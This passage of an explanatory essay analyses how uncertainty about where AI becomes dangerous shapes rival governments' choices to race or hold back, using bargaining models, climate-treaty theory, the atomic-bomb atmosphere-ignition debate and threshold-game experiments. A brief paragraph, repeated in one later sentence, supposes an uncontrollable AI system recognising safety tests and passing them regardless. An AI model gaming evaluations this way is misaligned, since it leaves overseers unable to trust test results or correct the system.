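Even honest estimates may not reveal how much evidence is behind them. In another version of the coin example, one person sees three heads in four tosses and the other sees one head in four. Their estimates are again two-thirds and one-third, but neither knows how many tosses the other has made. Aumann's theorem implies that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates. Governments could agree faster by sharing the evidence itself, but that might expose their intelligence sources or technical secrets.

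### What one new piece of evidence can change

Even if neither government trusts the other's estimate, both may trust new evidence. Suppose an independent study puts the threshold at 90, with a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief, tells each government to move this fraction of the way towards the study's result:

σ² / (σ² + 10²)

where σ is the standard deviation of its own estimate. A government with a standard deviation of 5 moves one-fifth of the way, and one with a standard deviation of 20 moves four-fifths.

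| Original standard deviation | A's new threshold | B's new threshold | A's chance of danger | B's chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 98 | 96% | 4% |
| 20 | 88 | 92 | 59% | 41% |

The study narrows the gap between unsure governments from 20 points to 4. Confident governments would need 16 independent studies like it, all pointing to 90, to get equally close.

This calculation assumes that both governments interpret the evidence in the same way. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that people with different priors can remain divided after seeing the same endless stream of evidence, even if they are only slightly unsure how to interpret it. For example, inspectors who found radioactive residue at three sites might take it as proof of a secret weapons programme, but if they found residue everywhere in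 the country, they would start to doubt their instruments. Whether disagreement persists depends on how likely people think very unexpected interpretations are. In one of the paper's main examples, disagreement disappears if people's uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence follows a bell curve.

AI safety tests could cause a similar dispute if the same result moves the two governments' estimates in opposite directions. Suppose both think there is a 50 percent chance that people can control a new system, and the system then passes every test. B thinks a controllable system would pass 90 percent of the time and an uncontrollable one 30 percent, so it raises its estimate of controllability to 75 percent. A thinks a controllable system would pass 80 percent of the time but an uncontrollable one would recognize the tests and always pass, so it lowers its estimate to 44 percent.

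### Waiting to persuade

People may also put off an agreement because they expect future evidence to support their view. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) models two parties dividing a dollar. In each round, chance determines which of them proposes a split. If the other refuses, the dollar loses some value and they try again. Proposing more often gives a party more bargaining power, because the proposer only has to offer what the other party expects to get by refusing.

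Suppose each party thinks it will propose 80 percent of the time, and holds this belief about as firmly as if it had already watched ten rounds. The dollar loses 1 percent of its value per round. Each knows that the other disagrees about who will propose more often, but waiting can still seem worthwhile:

1. Each party expects to make most of the coming proposals.
2. It therefore expects the other to notice and change its mind. After one round, the other's estimate of its chance of proposing could rise from 20 to 27 percent.
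3. It expects the other to accept a smaller share once the other has lost faith in its own bargaining power.
4. Each therefore values waiting at about 56 cents, and no split of a dollar can give both that much.
5. As the rounds pass, each new proposal changes their beliefs less. Eventually the cost of waiting exceeds what either hopes to gain, and they settle.

In this example, the parties settle after 11 rounds without agreement, when the dollar has lost about 10 percent of its value. They still disagree about who will propose more often, and their estimates of their own chances of proposing add up to 129 percent, down from 160 percent at the start. They settle anyway because they have almost stopped learning.

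Yildiz measures optimism by how much the two estimates add up to beyond 1. In the example, this excess is 0.6 at the start and 6 / (10 + t) after t rounds. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010), which corrects a mistake in the original proof, compares how much the excess falls in a round with the loss from delay, about 0.01 here. The parties keep waiting while the fall is more than twice this loss, and they settle by the time it drops below the loss. Delay can destroy about 17 percent of what the parties are dividing.

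Very firm beliefs instead lead the parties to settle at once. If each party held its belief as firmly as if it had watched 100 rounds, one proposal would raise the other's estimate only from 20 to 21 percent, leaving little hope of persuasion. In an earlier paper, *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz also found that parties agree immediately if they will stay optimistic for long enough. An opponent who stays optimistic will demand a large share in any future round, so the proposer has little to gain by waiting.

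Lawsuits give some support to the theory. Yildiz's review describes a study by Watanabe of medical malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999. Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96 percent, while defendants put it at 30 percent. The actual chance was about 50 percent. A model in which both sides learned as the case went on predicted an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, close to the actual 7.4. Watanabe inferred the initial beliefs from the model rather than by asking the parties.

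### If both expect the next systems to prove them right

Yildiz studied bargaining power, so applying his work to AI danger is an inference. Suppose State A wants a strict limit on AI development and State B wants a loose one. A expects the next generation of systems to show warning signs that will change B's mind, while B expects those systems to behave well and change A's mind. Each may then reject a compromise it would accept if it expected no further evidence.

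Evidence from the next AI systems might help A and B settle. In Vasserman and Yildiz (2019), *Pretrial negotiations under optimism*, litigants who are waiting for public information settle as soon as it arrives. Litigants can wait without making the original injury worse, but governments that wait for evidence from more capable AI systems have to let someone build them. If A is right that the threshold is 80, a system at 90 could prove it by causing the disaster that A fears. Only an earlier warning could safely prove A right, while each generation that causes no trouble supports B.

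The delay depends on each side believing it can persuade the other. If both governments have very firm beliefs and know this about each other, neither has much reason to wait. In Yildiz's model, they settle immediately because both gain from a deal. If B prefers racing to any deal A can offer, they would instead start racing right away. Governments may also pretend to be firmer than they are, since Yildiz expects a reputation for stubbornness to discourage the other side from trying to persuade them.

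A conditional agreement might avoid the delay. Yildiz describes contracts in which the defendant pays a lot after losing in court and a little after winning. Each side can sign because it expects to win. A and B could agree now that the limit on AI will tighten if the next systems fail certain tests and loosen if they pass. ODNI already asks analysts to identify evidence that would change their uncertainty, and governments could use this to choose the tests. But A and B would have to agree in advance on what a pass meant. If A believed that dangerous systems could recognize the tests and so pass them, it would have little reason to accept a looser limit after a pass.

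### When confidence harms restraint

A government that is sure a race would end in disaster may hold back whatever its rival believes, but only if holding back reduces the danger even when the rival does not do the same. It does in the model of Roussel and colleagues, but not in the RAND model.

The table compares the two models when each state knows what the other believes. The percentages are the estimates from the earlier examples, with standard deviations of 5 for a sure state and 20 for an unsure one. A disaster lowers a state's payoff by 30 in the RAND model and by twice the value of the prize in the model of Roussel and colleagues. In the second model, with evenly matched states and the speeds used earlier, a state pauses alongside its rival if it puts the chance of disaster at 13 percent or more, and pauses alone at 37 percent or more.

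| One state | The other state | RAND model | Model of Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of safety (2%) | Sure of safety (2%) | Both race | Both race |
| Sure of safety (2%) | Unsure, but expects safety (31%) | Both race | Both race |
| Sure of safety (2%) | Sure of danger (98%) | Both race | The first races and the second pauses |
| Unsure, but expects safety (31%) | Unsure, but expects safety (31%) | Both hold back, or both race | Both pause, or both race |
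| Unsure, but expects safety (31%) | Sure of danger (98%) | Both hold back, or both race | Both pause |
| Sure of danger (98%) | Sure of danger (98%) | Both hold back, or both race | Both pause |

In both models, one state's confidence in safety is enough to prevent mutual restraint. If that state became less sure but kept the same best guess, it would be willing to hold back alongside an unsure rival, even if neither state thought a disaster more likely than not.

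A state's confidence that AI is dangerous can make restraint more secure. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, an unsure state can pause without fear of being left behind if it knows its rival will pause regardless.

If the rival is sure that racing is safe, the worried state still pauses, but by its own estimate this lowers the chance of disaster only from 98 to 80 percent. If the worried state is wrong and the threshold is really at 100, its pause gives the rival an 82 percent chance of winning and prevents no disaster, because racing to 90 would have been safe.

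## When does not knowing make rivals more careful?

Two governments that are unsure whether a race would end in disaster may both hold back, while two governments confident that it would not would race. Scholars of international agreements have long argued that countries sometimes cooperate better when they know less. How much uncertainty helps depends on whether countries are unsure who will gain from an agreement, who would win a race without one, or where the danger begins.

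### Who will gain from an agreement

Young, a scholar of international institutions, argued in 1994 that governments reach agreement more easily if they can't tell how the costs and benefits will be shared. If nobody knows whom a rule will favour, everyone has a reason to want a fair and useful one. Young called this the veil of uncertainty, a phrase from Brennan and Buchanan's work on constitutions.

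Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, test the idea with a model of climate agreements. Countries first decide whether to join an agreement and then how much to cut their emissions. Country i's payoff is:

γᵢ × (all countries' cuts) − (own cut)² / 2

where γᵢ is country i's benefit from each unit of cuts, wherever they take place. Members choose the cuts that are best for the group, and outsiders choose what is best for themselves.

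Suppose two countries have γ = 1 and γ = 2. Without an agreement, they cut by 1 and 2 units. Under an agreement, each cuts by 3, because each unit cut is worth 3 to the two together.

| | Low-benefit country (γ = 1) | High-benefit country (γ = 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.5 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Agreement | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

If the countries know their own benefits, the low-benefit country refuses to sign, because the agreement would leave it worse off by 1. If they find out only after signing, each expects 4.5 with the agreement and 3.25 without it, so both sign. Even when the countries know their benefits, the high-benefit country could get the other to sign by paying it between 1 and 3.5.

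Na and Shin (1998) found that learning could harm cooperation among three countries in this way, and Finus and Pintassilgo extend the result to larger groups. Three countries form an agreement when countries don't know their own benefits before joining, but when they do know, no agreement among three countries is stable, and in larger groups only the two countries with the most to gain sign one. Payments between members can reverse the result. With ten or more countries, knowing the benefits in advance then leads to the highest total payoff, because countries that differ more gain more from working together. In *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2012) also reach much more positive conclusions about learning when they allow payments in a more detailed model of the world's regions.

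A danger threshold that is the same for both rivals is a different kind of unknown, since it affects how much everyone loses. Finus and Pintassilgo examine a similar case, in which all countries benefit equally from emissions cuts but do not know by how much. Not knowing does not increase cooperation in this case, because three countries join the agreement whether or not they learn the size of the benefit. Learning it helps them because they can then cut by the right amount.

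Kolstad and Ulph reached a less favourable result for learning, in a model where each country either cuts its emissions or does not. For example, suppose that a cut costs a country 9 and gives each of ten countries a benefit of either 2 or 5, with equal probability. Members cut only if there are enough of them for the group to gain. That takes five members if the benefit is 2, two if it is 5, and three if they know only the average, 3.5.

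| | Average number of members | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Countries learn the benefit before joining | 3.5 | 68.5 |
| Countries never learn it | 3 | 78 |

Learning makes the agreement larger on average but less useful, because many countries join only when each cut does little good. A choice between racing and pausing is also all-or-nothing, but this effect doesn't apply to two rivals. It requires a group whose size can vary, and two rivals either both hold back or have no agreement.

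Not knowing who will gain can also prevent a useful change. Fernandez and Rodrik showed this in 1991 for trade reform. Suppose 40 of 100 voters know a reform will gain them one unit each. The other 60 know only that 20 of them will gain one unit and 40 will lose one. Each of the 60 expects to lose a third of a unit on average, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it. This differs from the climate example, where both countries had the same chance of being the one that gained, because 40 voters already knew they would gain and the rest were more likely to lose.

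A veil of uncertainty could help AI rivals agree to limit development if each thought it was as likely as the other to benefit. But a government that is confident of its lead can work out whether a limit would preserve that lead or prevent it from winning, and its rival can do the same.

### Who is ahead

Rivals may be more careful if they don't know their own capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which states know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own.

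The result is easiest to follow when the better performer always wins. Each state then chooses a safety level of

μ / (2η)

capped at 1, where μ is the range of possible capabilities and η is enmity, or how much a state minds its rival's success. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If each state knows its own capability, the chance is 49.5 percent.

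At a safety level of 0.8, a state gains nothing by cutting safety a little further. A cut of 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would change the result only if the two states were almost level. Winning is worth 0.72 more than losing, so the expected gain is about 0.005. But the cut also makes the state's victory 0.01 less safe, and since the state expects to win half the time, the expected loss is also 0.005.

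A state that knows it is weak, or level with its rival, has more reason to take risks, as described earlier.

The contrast remains when luck plays some part. The table uses the same values of μ and η. The parameter m is decisiveness, or how likely a small lead is to win.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of disaster if neither knows any capability | Chance of disaster if both know they are level |
|---|---|---|
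| 5 | 1% | 56% |
| 10 | 11% | 78% |

In both columns, the states know exactly how likely a given safety level is to cause a disaster. They are careful because they doubt that taking a risk would benefit them.

This kind of ignorance would be hard to preserve. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on what states know, since a real government has at least some idea of how its resources contribute to progress. Each government also has a reason to measure its own strength if it can do so without its rival noticing, since it can only gain from a result it is free to ignore. But if both did so, they would return to the more dangerous case in which each privately knows its own strength.

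### How much luck matters

Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. In their model, a state pauses if C, the harm of a disaster measured in multiples of the prize, is high enough. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their equations, however, one of the two states always wins the race, and σ changes how much luck affects which one wins.

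The equations use the same contest as Emery-Xu and colleagues, with σ equal to 1/m. If two states are equally capable and one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/σ))

This is 82 percent with σ = 0.1 and 68 percent with σ = 0.2, so a state gains less by racing when σ is higher. The chance that a racing winner loses control is 15 percent in both cases, so a higher σ doesn't make the states less sure of the danger.

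Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would not affect these decisions. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that anyone can build it, and otherwise nothing happens. This halves the expected gains and losses from both racing and pausing, so whichever was better before is still better. Such doubt could discourage a race only if racing itself were expensive.

Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be easier to sustain if the states don't know who is ahead, but they leave this case to future work. We can extend their model to cover it by supposing that one state leads by 0.2 and that each thinks it is as likely to be ahead as behind. The table shows how high C must be for a state to pause if the prize is winner-takes-all.

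| Situation | σ | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states are level and know it | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The states are level and know it, with more luck | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One leads by 0.2, and this is the state that knows it trails | 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| One leads by 0.2, but neither knows which | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

In this example, hiding the lead makes rivals slightly more careful than adding luck does, because a state that might already be ahead could be risking disaster to win a race it would have won anyway.

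These changes can be large enough to make both states pause even when they disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Earlier, a worried state with C = 5 and an optimistic one with C = 1 both raced when they were level and σ was 0.1. If σ is 0.2, the worried state pauses whatever its rival does, and the optimist then prefers to pause too. The same happens if σ stays at 0.1 but neither state knows which of them leads. In both cases, a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome.

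Uncertainty makes rival states more careful only if both recognize how much depends on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners on safety if it thought its rival expected a small lead to be decisive, even if it disagreed.

### Where the danger begins

None of these results show that people become more careful when they don't know where a disaster begins. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, studies this question with a model of people who share a natural resource. One example is a freshwater reservoir near the sea that rain refills every year. If the users take too much, salt water may get in and ruin it for good. They know how much they have taken safely in the past but not how much more they could take.

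Each year, the users share the amount they know is safe, and each may take extra. If their total reaches the threshold, they lose the reservoir. If it stays below, they learn that the new amount is also safe, but not how close they came to the threshold. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon, which can seem fine until it bursts.

If the amount of water used safely in the past is enough, each user may prefer not to take more as long as the others don't either. Diekert calls this the cautious equilibrium. If that amount is too low to satisfy them, they increase their use once and, if the reservoir survives, never increase it again. Splitting the increase into smaller steps would delay the benefit without reducing the risk, because the users would still cross the threshold if it lay anywhere along the way.

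Diekert also works through a numerical example in which the reservoir holds 100 units, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each user's benefit is the square root of the water it gets. The table applies Diekert's formulas to two users who have safely taken a total of 20 units. Patience is how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now.

| Patience | Safe amount at which they stop experimenting | Amount they try, starting from 20 | Chance of ruining the reservoir |
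|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36 | 36 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 43 | 47 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 87 | 83% |

Users with a patience of 0.8 would therefore stay at 45 units if they knew that amount was safe, but if they started from 20, they would accept a one-in-three chance of losing everything. A single owner would take less risk, increasing use from 20 to 40 with a 25 percent chance of disaster. With two users, each gets all of its own extra water but bears only part of the expected loss. Ten users starting from 20 would empty the reservoir at once.

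Not knowing the threshold can make the same two users either more or less careful. If the threshold is 60 and they have safely taken 45, they stay there and give up 15 units they could have taken without harm. If it is 30 and they have safely taken 20, not knowing leads them to try 47 and ruin the reservoir, when they could have taken 30 forever. Their caution depends on having something valuable to lose as well as on their doubt.

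Whether doubt makes rivals more careful also depends on how much of it concerns nearby danger. If the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 200, the users would have an even chance of safely taking all 100 units. They would then stop experimenting only at a safe amount of about 86, instead of 43. Widening the range upward makes them bolder. In the earlier example of a government that expected AI to be safe, greater doubt increased its fear because it made a nearby threshold more likely.

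### Why the users may still go too far

Immediate exhaustion is always an equilibrium, even when a cautious one also exists, as in the coordination games described earlier. If a user expects the others to take as much as they can, it expects the reservoir to be lost whatever it does, and holding back would only reduce its share of the last water.

The users may need only a little trust to avoid it. Suppose two users with a patience of 0.8 have safely taken 50 units. If both stay there, each expects a total benefit of 25 over time. A user that grabs the rest gets 8.7 if the other holds back and 7.1 if the other grabs too. A user that holds back alone gets 5. Each should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same.

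AI rivals resemble these users if the safe amount stands for the most capable systems that people have run without losing control, and if those systems are valuable enough to satisfy both governments. But Diekert's users share any newly discovered safe amount equally. A government that successfully built a more capable system could keep the benefit to itself and perhaps gain a lasting lead, so it would have a stronger reason to take the risk than Diekert's users do.

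Developers also can't always move straight to the level they want, because each generation of AI systems builds on the last. Diekert finds that limits on the size of each step make users more cautious overall. If the two users with a patience of 0.8 had to stop at 40 on the way up from 20, they would then aim for 43 instead of 47, because by then they would have more to lose. Their total chance of disaster would fall from 33 to 29 percent.

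If the damage takes time to appear, users may take more risk, because they care less about distant losses. The delay could also lead them to think they were safe after they had crossed the threshold. Diekert leaves warning signs that reveal the threshold before anyone crosses it to future work. For AI, such signs could make small steps much more useful than they are in the basic model.

The users in Diekert's model are identical and start with the same beliefs about the threshold. If they disagreed, some might want to experiment, and one confident user could ruin the reservoir for everyone, much as one confident government can prevent mutual restraint in the earlier examples. So Diekert's cautious equilibrium supports shared-fate restraint only when both rivals take a nearby danger seriously.

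### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, American scientists faced a possible disaster with an unknown threshold. As Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts, the physicist Edward Teller reportedly calculated that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the air. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse. If the reaction kept spreading, it would end life on Earth, including in the country that had set off the bomb.

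The scientists disagreed about how seriously to take this. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, later said he "didn't believe it from the first minute". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Arthur Compton, another leading physicist on the project, was more alarmed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

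The answer depended on whether heated air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated this in an August 1946 report, a year after the first nuclear test. They deliberately used assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as a high estimate of how readily nitrogen nuclei react. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, and they concluded that the reaction was unlikely to sustain itself.

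They were still not completely certain. The margin of safety shrank at extremely high temperatures, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was poor. In 1979, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out a spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. They calculated that even if the oceans contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

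The wartime doubt led to more calculations but did not stop the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more work, and that he and others remained worried until after the first test in July 1945. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the explosion, recalled that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

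German leaders may have had a similar worry. The Inside Science article (Yiu, 2020) quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep nuclear fission under control with absolute certainty, or whether it might continue as a chain reaction. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer adds that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the Earth might become a glowing star.

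This is one man's recollection, published long after the war, and it does not show that the worry stopped Germany from building a bomb. The two sides may also have feared different things, since Teller worried about fusion in the air, while Speer describes a fission reaction that might not stop.

Nothing suggests that either side knew of the other's doubts. Nautilus reports that the American calculations stayed secret until 1973. Each side may therefore have feared a disaster that would ruin everyone, without knowing that the other feared it too. The Americans had little reason to expect German restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues give uncertainty about Germany's progress as one reason the United States put development ahead of safety.

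Fear of Germany cannot be the whole explanation, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become clear that Germany would lose the war. By then, even proof that the Germans were worried might have made little difference. Such proof might have mattered more earlier in the war, but neither government could easily have raised the subject, because warning the enemy that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere would have revealed that it was thinking of building one.

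## Why did cooperation collapse in experiments with an uncertain threshold?

Secrecy and fear of Germany also influenced the builders of the atomic bomb, so their case can't show the effect of doubt about the threshold alone. Economists and psychologists have studied that effect in laboratory games, telling some groups exactly where a disaster begins and giving others only a range. Most of these researchers had climate change in mind, but the games apply to any shared disaster that people can avoid through small sacrifices.

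### The poker-chip experiment

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student got €11 to buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. Buying chips corresponds to restraint, since each chip costs its buyer money and helps protect the whole group.

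The students first proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, knowing that neither was binding. They then chose their contributions simultaneously. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a spinning wheel set it afterwards, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Threshold | Loss | Groups that avoided disaster | Average total pledged | Average total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
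| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster 18 times out of 20. Both failures happened because one student gave far fewer chips than promised. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 gave so little that disaster was certain. The other four had between an 80 and 93 percent chance of disaster, and all four met it when the wheel was spun.

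When the threshold was known, 98 percent of students gave at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, about four in five gave fewer than they had pledged. Students also proposed higher targets under uncertainty, averaging about 166 chips instead of 150, but only about a third proposed the 200 that would have guaranteed safety. In a questionnaire, students said that a lower target seemed more credible and so more likely to encourage others. Because they were using proposals and pledges to influence each other, neither was a reliable sign of what anyone would do.

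Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but the experiment was a weak test of this because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than a student could save by giving nothing. If everyone else gave 15 chips, a student who gave none would save €5.25, after allowing for the lost €0.05 payments. If the loss had ranged from €0 to €8, its average of €4 would have been too small to make cooperation stable, even with a known threshold.

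### Why the expensive chips were not worth buying

A group with an uncertain threshold did best if every student gave all 20 of their chips. Each student then ended up with €30, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything. But a student acting in their own interest had little reason to give the expensive chips.

If the threshold is 150 and the group is one chip short, a €1 chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from that reduction and €0.05 from the payment, for a total of €0.20. The other nine students gain €1.80 between them, so buying the chip benefits the group but leaves the buyer €0.80 worse off.

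Cooperation can then unravel in three steps:

1. Suppose everyone plans to give 20 chips. A student who drops the ten expensive ones saves €10 and loses only €2 in expected benefits.
2. If everyone does this, the group gives 100 chips, which is too few to provide any protection.
3. A cheap chip now costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05, so a student who cares only about money gives nothing.

In practice, just under a third of these students gave nothing. Slightly more gave exactly ten chips, which is where the second step ends.

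An expensive chip pays for itself if

b + L / R ≥ p

where b is the direct payment to the buyer, L is the loss in a disaster, R is the width of the range and p is the chip's price. For a loss of €15, the range can be no wider than 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. For a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to be at least €95.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) derived the same dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and tested it with five ranges, all centred on 150, using ten groups of ten students for each range.

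| Threshold | Return on a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed sharply where the theory predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not completely safe still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 therefore saved no groups, although more students kept their word.

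The results for a threshold of 150 and for one between 100 and 200 match those of the 2012 experiment, so they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a replication. Experimenters in Vienna later ran a similar game with cheaper chips and no practice rounds. Theory again predicted a collapse, but uncertainty about the threshold did not significantly reduce contributions, and most participants kept their pledges despite the clear incentive to give less.

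### When wider uncertainty increases restraint

Uncertainty about the threshold can also lead people to give more if what they are paying for is valuable enough, as McBride (2006) proved in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*.

Suppose five people each decide whether to give one token to a project, which goes ahead if enough of them give. A token makes a difference only if the others give exactly one fewer than the project needs. A person who cares only about the expected payoff therefore gives if the chance that their token makes a difference is greater than the token's cost divided by the project's value to that person.

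If the project needs three tokens, three people can each be sure their token is decisive. If it is equally likely to need two, three or four, a fourth token has a one-in-three chance of being decisive. The table shows the largest number of people who would give in equilibrium.

| Cost as a share of the project's value | Needs 3 | Needs 2 to 4 | Needs 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
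| 30% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 15% | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When the threshold is uncertain, people contribute extra if the stakes are high, in case the threshold is higher than expected, but stop contributing if the stakes are low. At intermediate stakes, a little uncertainty increases contributions and more uncertainty ends them.

McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, tested this with students in Los Angeles and found only moderate support. For a project worth three tokens, changing the threshold from exactly 3 to anywhere from 1 to 5 should have cut the number of contributors from three to zero, but in the later rounds the average fell only from 2.67 to 2.30. For a project worth six tokens, the same change should have raised the number from three to five, but it rose only from 3.43 to 3.56. Students were more likely to give when they thought their token would be decisive,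 but they followed the exact rule only about 65 percent of the time.

The same rise and fall can occur on the capability scale used earlier. Suppose a state estimates the danger threshold at 100. The leading systems will stay at 80 if both states hold back and reach 90 if either races. As in the RAND example, each country loses 30 in a disaster, and restraint is stable if racing adds more than 2 to the expected loss. Unlike in the earlier examples, holding back carries some risk, because systems at 80 might already be past the threshold.

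| Standard deviation | Chance of danger at 80 | Chance of danger at 90 | Expected loss added by racing | Is mutual restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.7 | No |
| 20 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 4.5 | Yes |
| 50 | 34.5% | 42.1% | 2.3 | Yes |
| 100 | 42.1% | 46.0% | 1.2 | No |

Restraint is stable when states are moderately sure of where the threshold lies. A state that is very sure of its estimate races because it thinks 90 is safe, and a state with hardly any idea where the threshold lies races because it thinks holding back would make little difference.

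Experience can change the result in the last row. If both states had run systems at 80 for long enough to be sure the systems were safe, they could rule out any threshold below 80. Racing would then add just over 2 to the expected loss, which is barely enough to make restraint stable. Diekert's reservoir users could be cautious for the same reason, whereas the students with poker chips had to pay for any safety at all.

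### Unknown odds

The students in the poker-chip game knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but governments have no such odds for AI. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people find it harder to cooperate when they don't know the odds. In the experiment, 180 students received €40 each and played in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of the money they had kept.

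Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew only that it lay between €0 and €240 and that the experimenters would draw it from a bag of numbered balls. For half of these groups, the bag held equal numbers of each ball. For the rest, a student in another room had chosen the mix without knowing its purpose.

Groups gave an average of €121 when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds and €83 when they knew neither. The difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the groups' first proposals and first-round contributions. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some other studies find that groups do worse without the odds, while others find no significant effect.

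Players' first-round contributions predicted their later contributions much better than their proposals did, especially when the odds were unknown. The group that gave the least overall, €26, put in only €6 in the first round. The most generous group with unknown odds gave €14 in the first round and €118 in total. When asked about fairness afterwards, 40 percent of students with unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the threshold. This suggests that a government could build more trust by making an early sacrifice that the other side can see than by setting an ambitious target.

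The average group that knew the odds gave about as much as was worthwhile, so the fall from €121 to €101 does not mean that cooperation collapsed. Complete safety would have cost €240, all the money the six players had. A group seeking the highest expected total payoff would have given €100 and accepted a 54 percent chance of disaster. Purely selfish players would have given €40 at most. In the poker-chip game, complete safety was worth buying, but groups gave less than half of what it required.

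### Do early warnings help?

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell used nearly the same ten-round game to test whether an early warning of this kind would help. They put 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six. After five rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower than they had been told.

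| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Only the more precise warning clearly increased contributions. Its effect on the chance of avoiding disaster was not statistically significant, though there were only ten groups of each kind. Even after this warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. Contributing $22 each would have guaranteed safety, while $20 each left a 50 percent chance of disaster. Only two groups in ten gave enough to guarantee safety.

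Hurlstone and colleagues note that uncertainty did less damage in this repeated game than in the poker-chip game, where almost no group had any chance of success. But the games also differed in that the first 100 poker chips provided no protection, whereas every dollar in the repeated game reduced the risk. They calculated that a group that maximized its total payoff without a warning would have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding disaster, so the 42 percent they observed was close to what full cooperation would have achieved.

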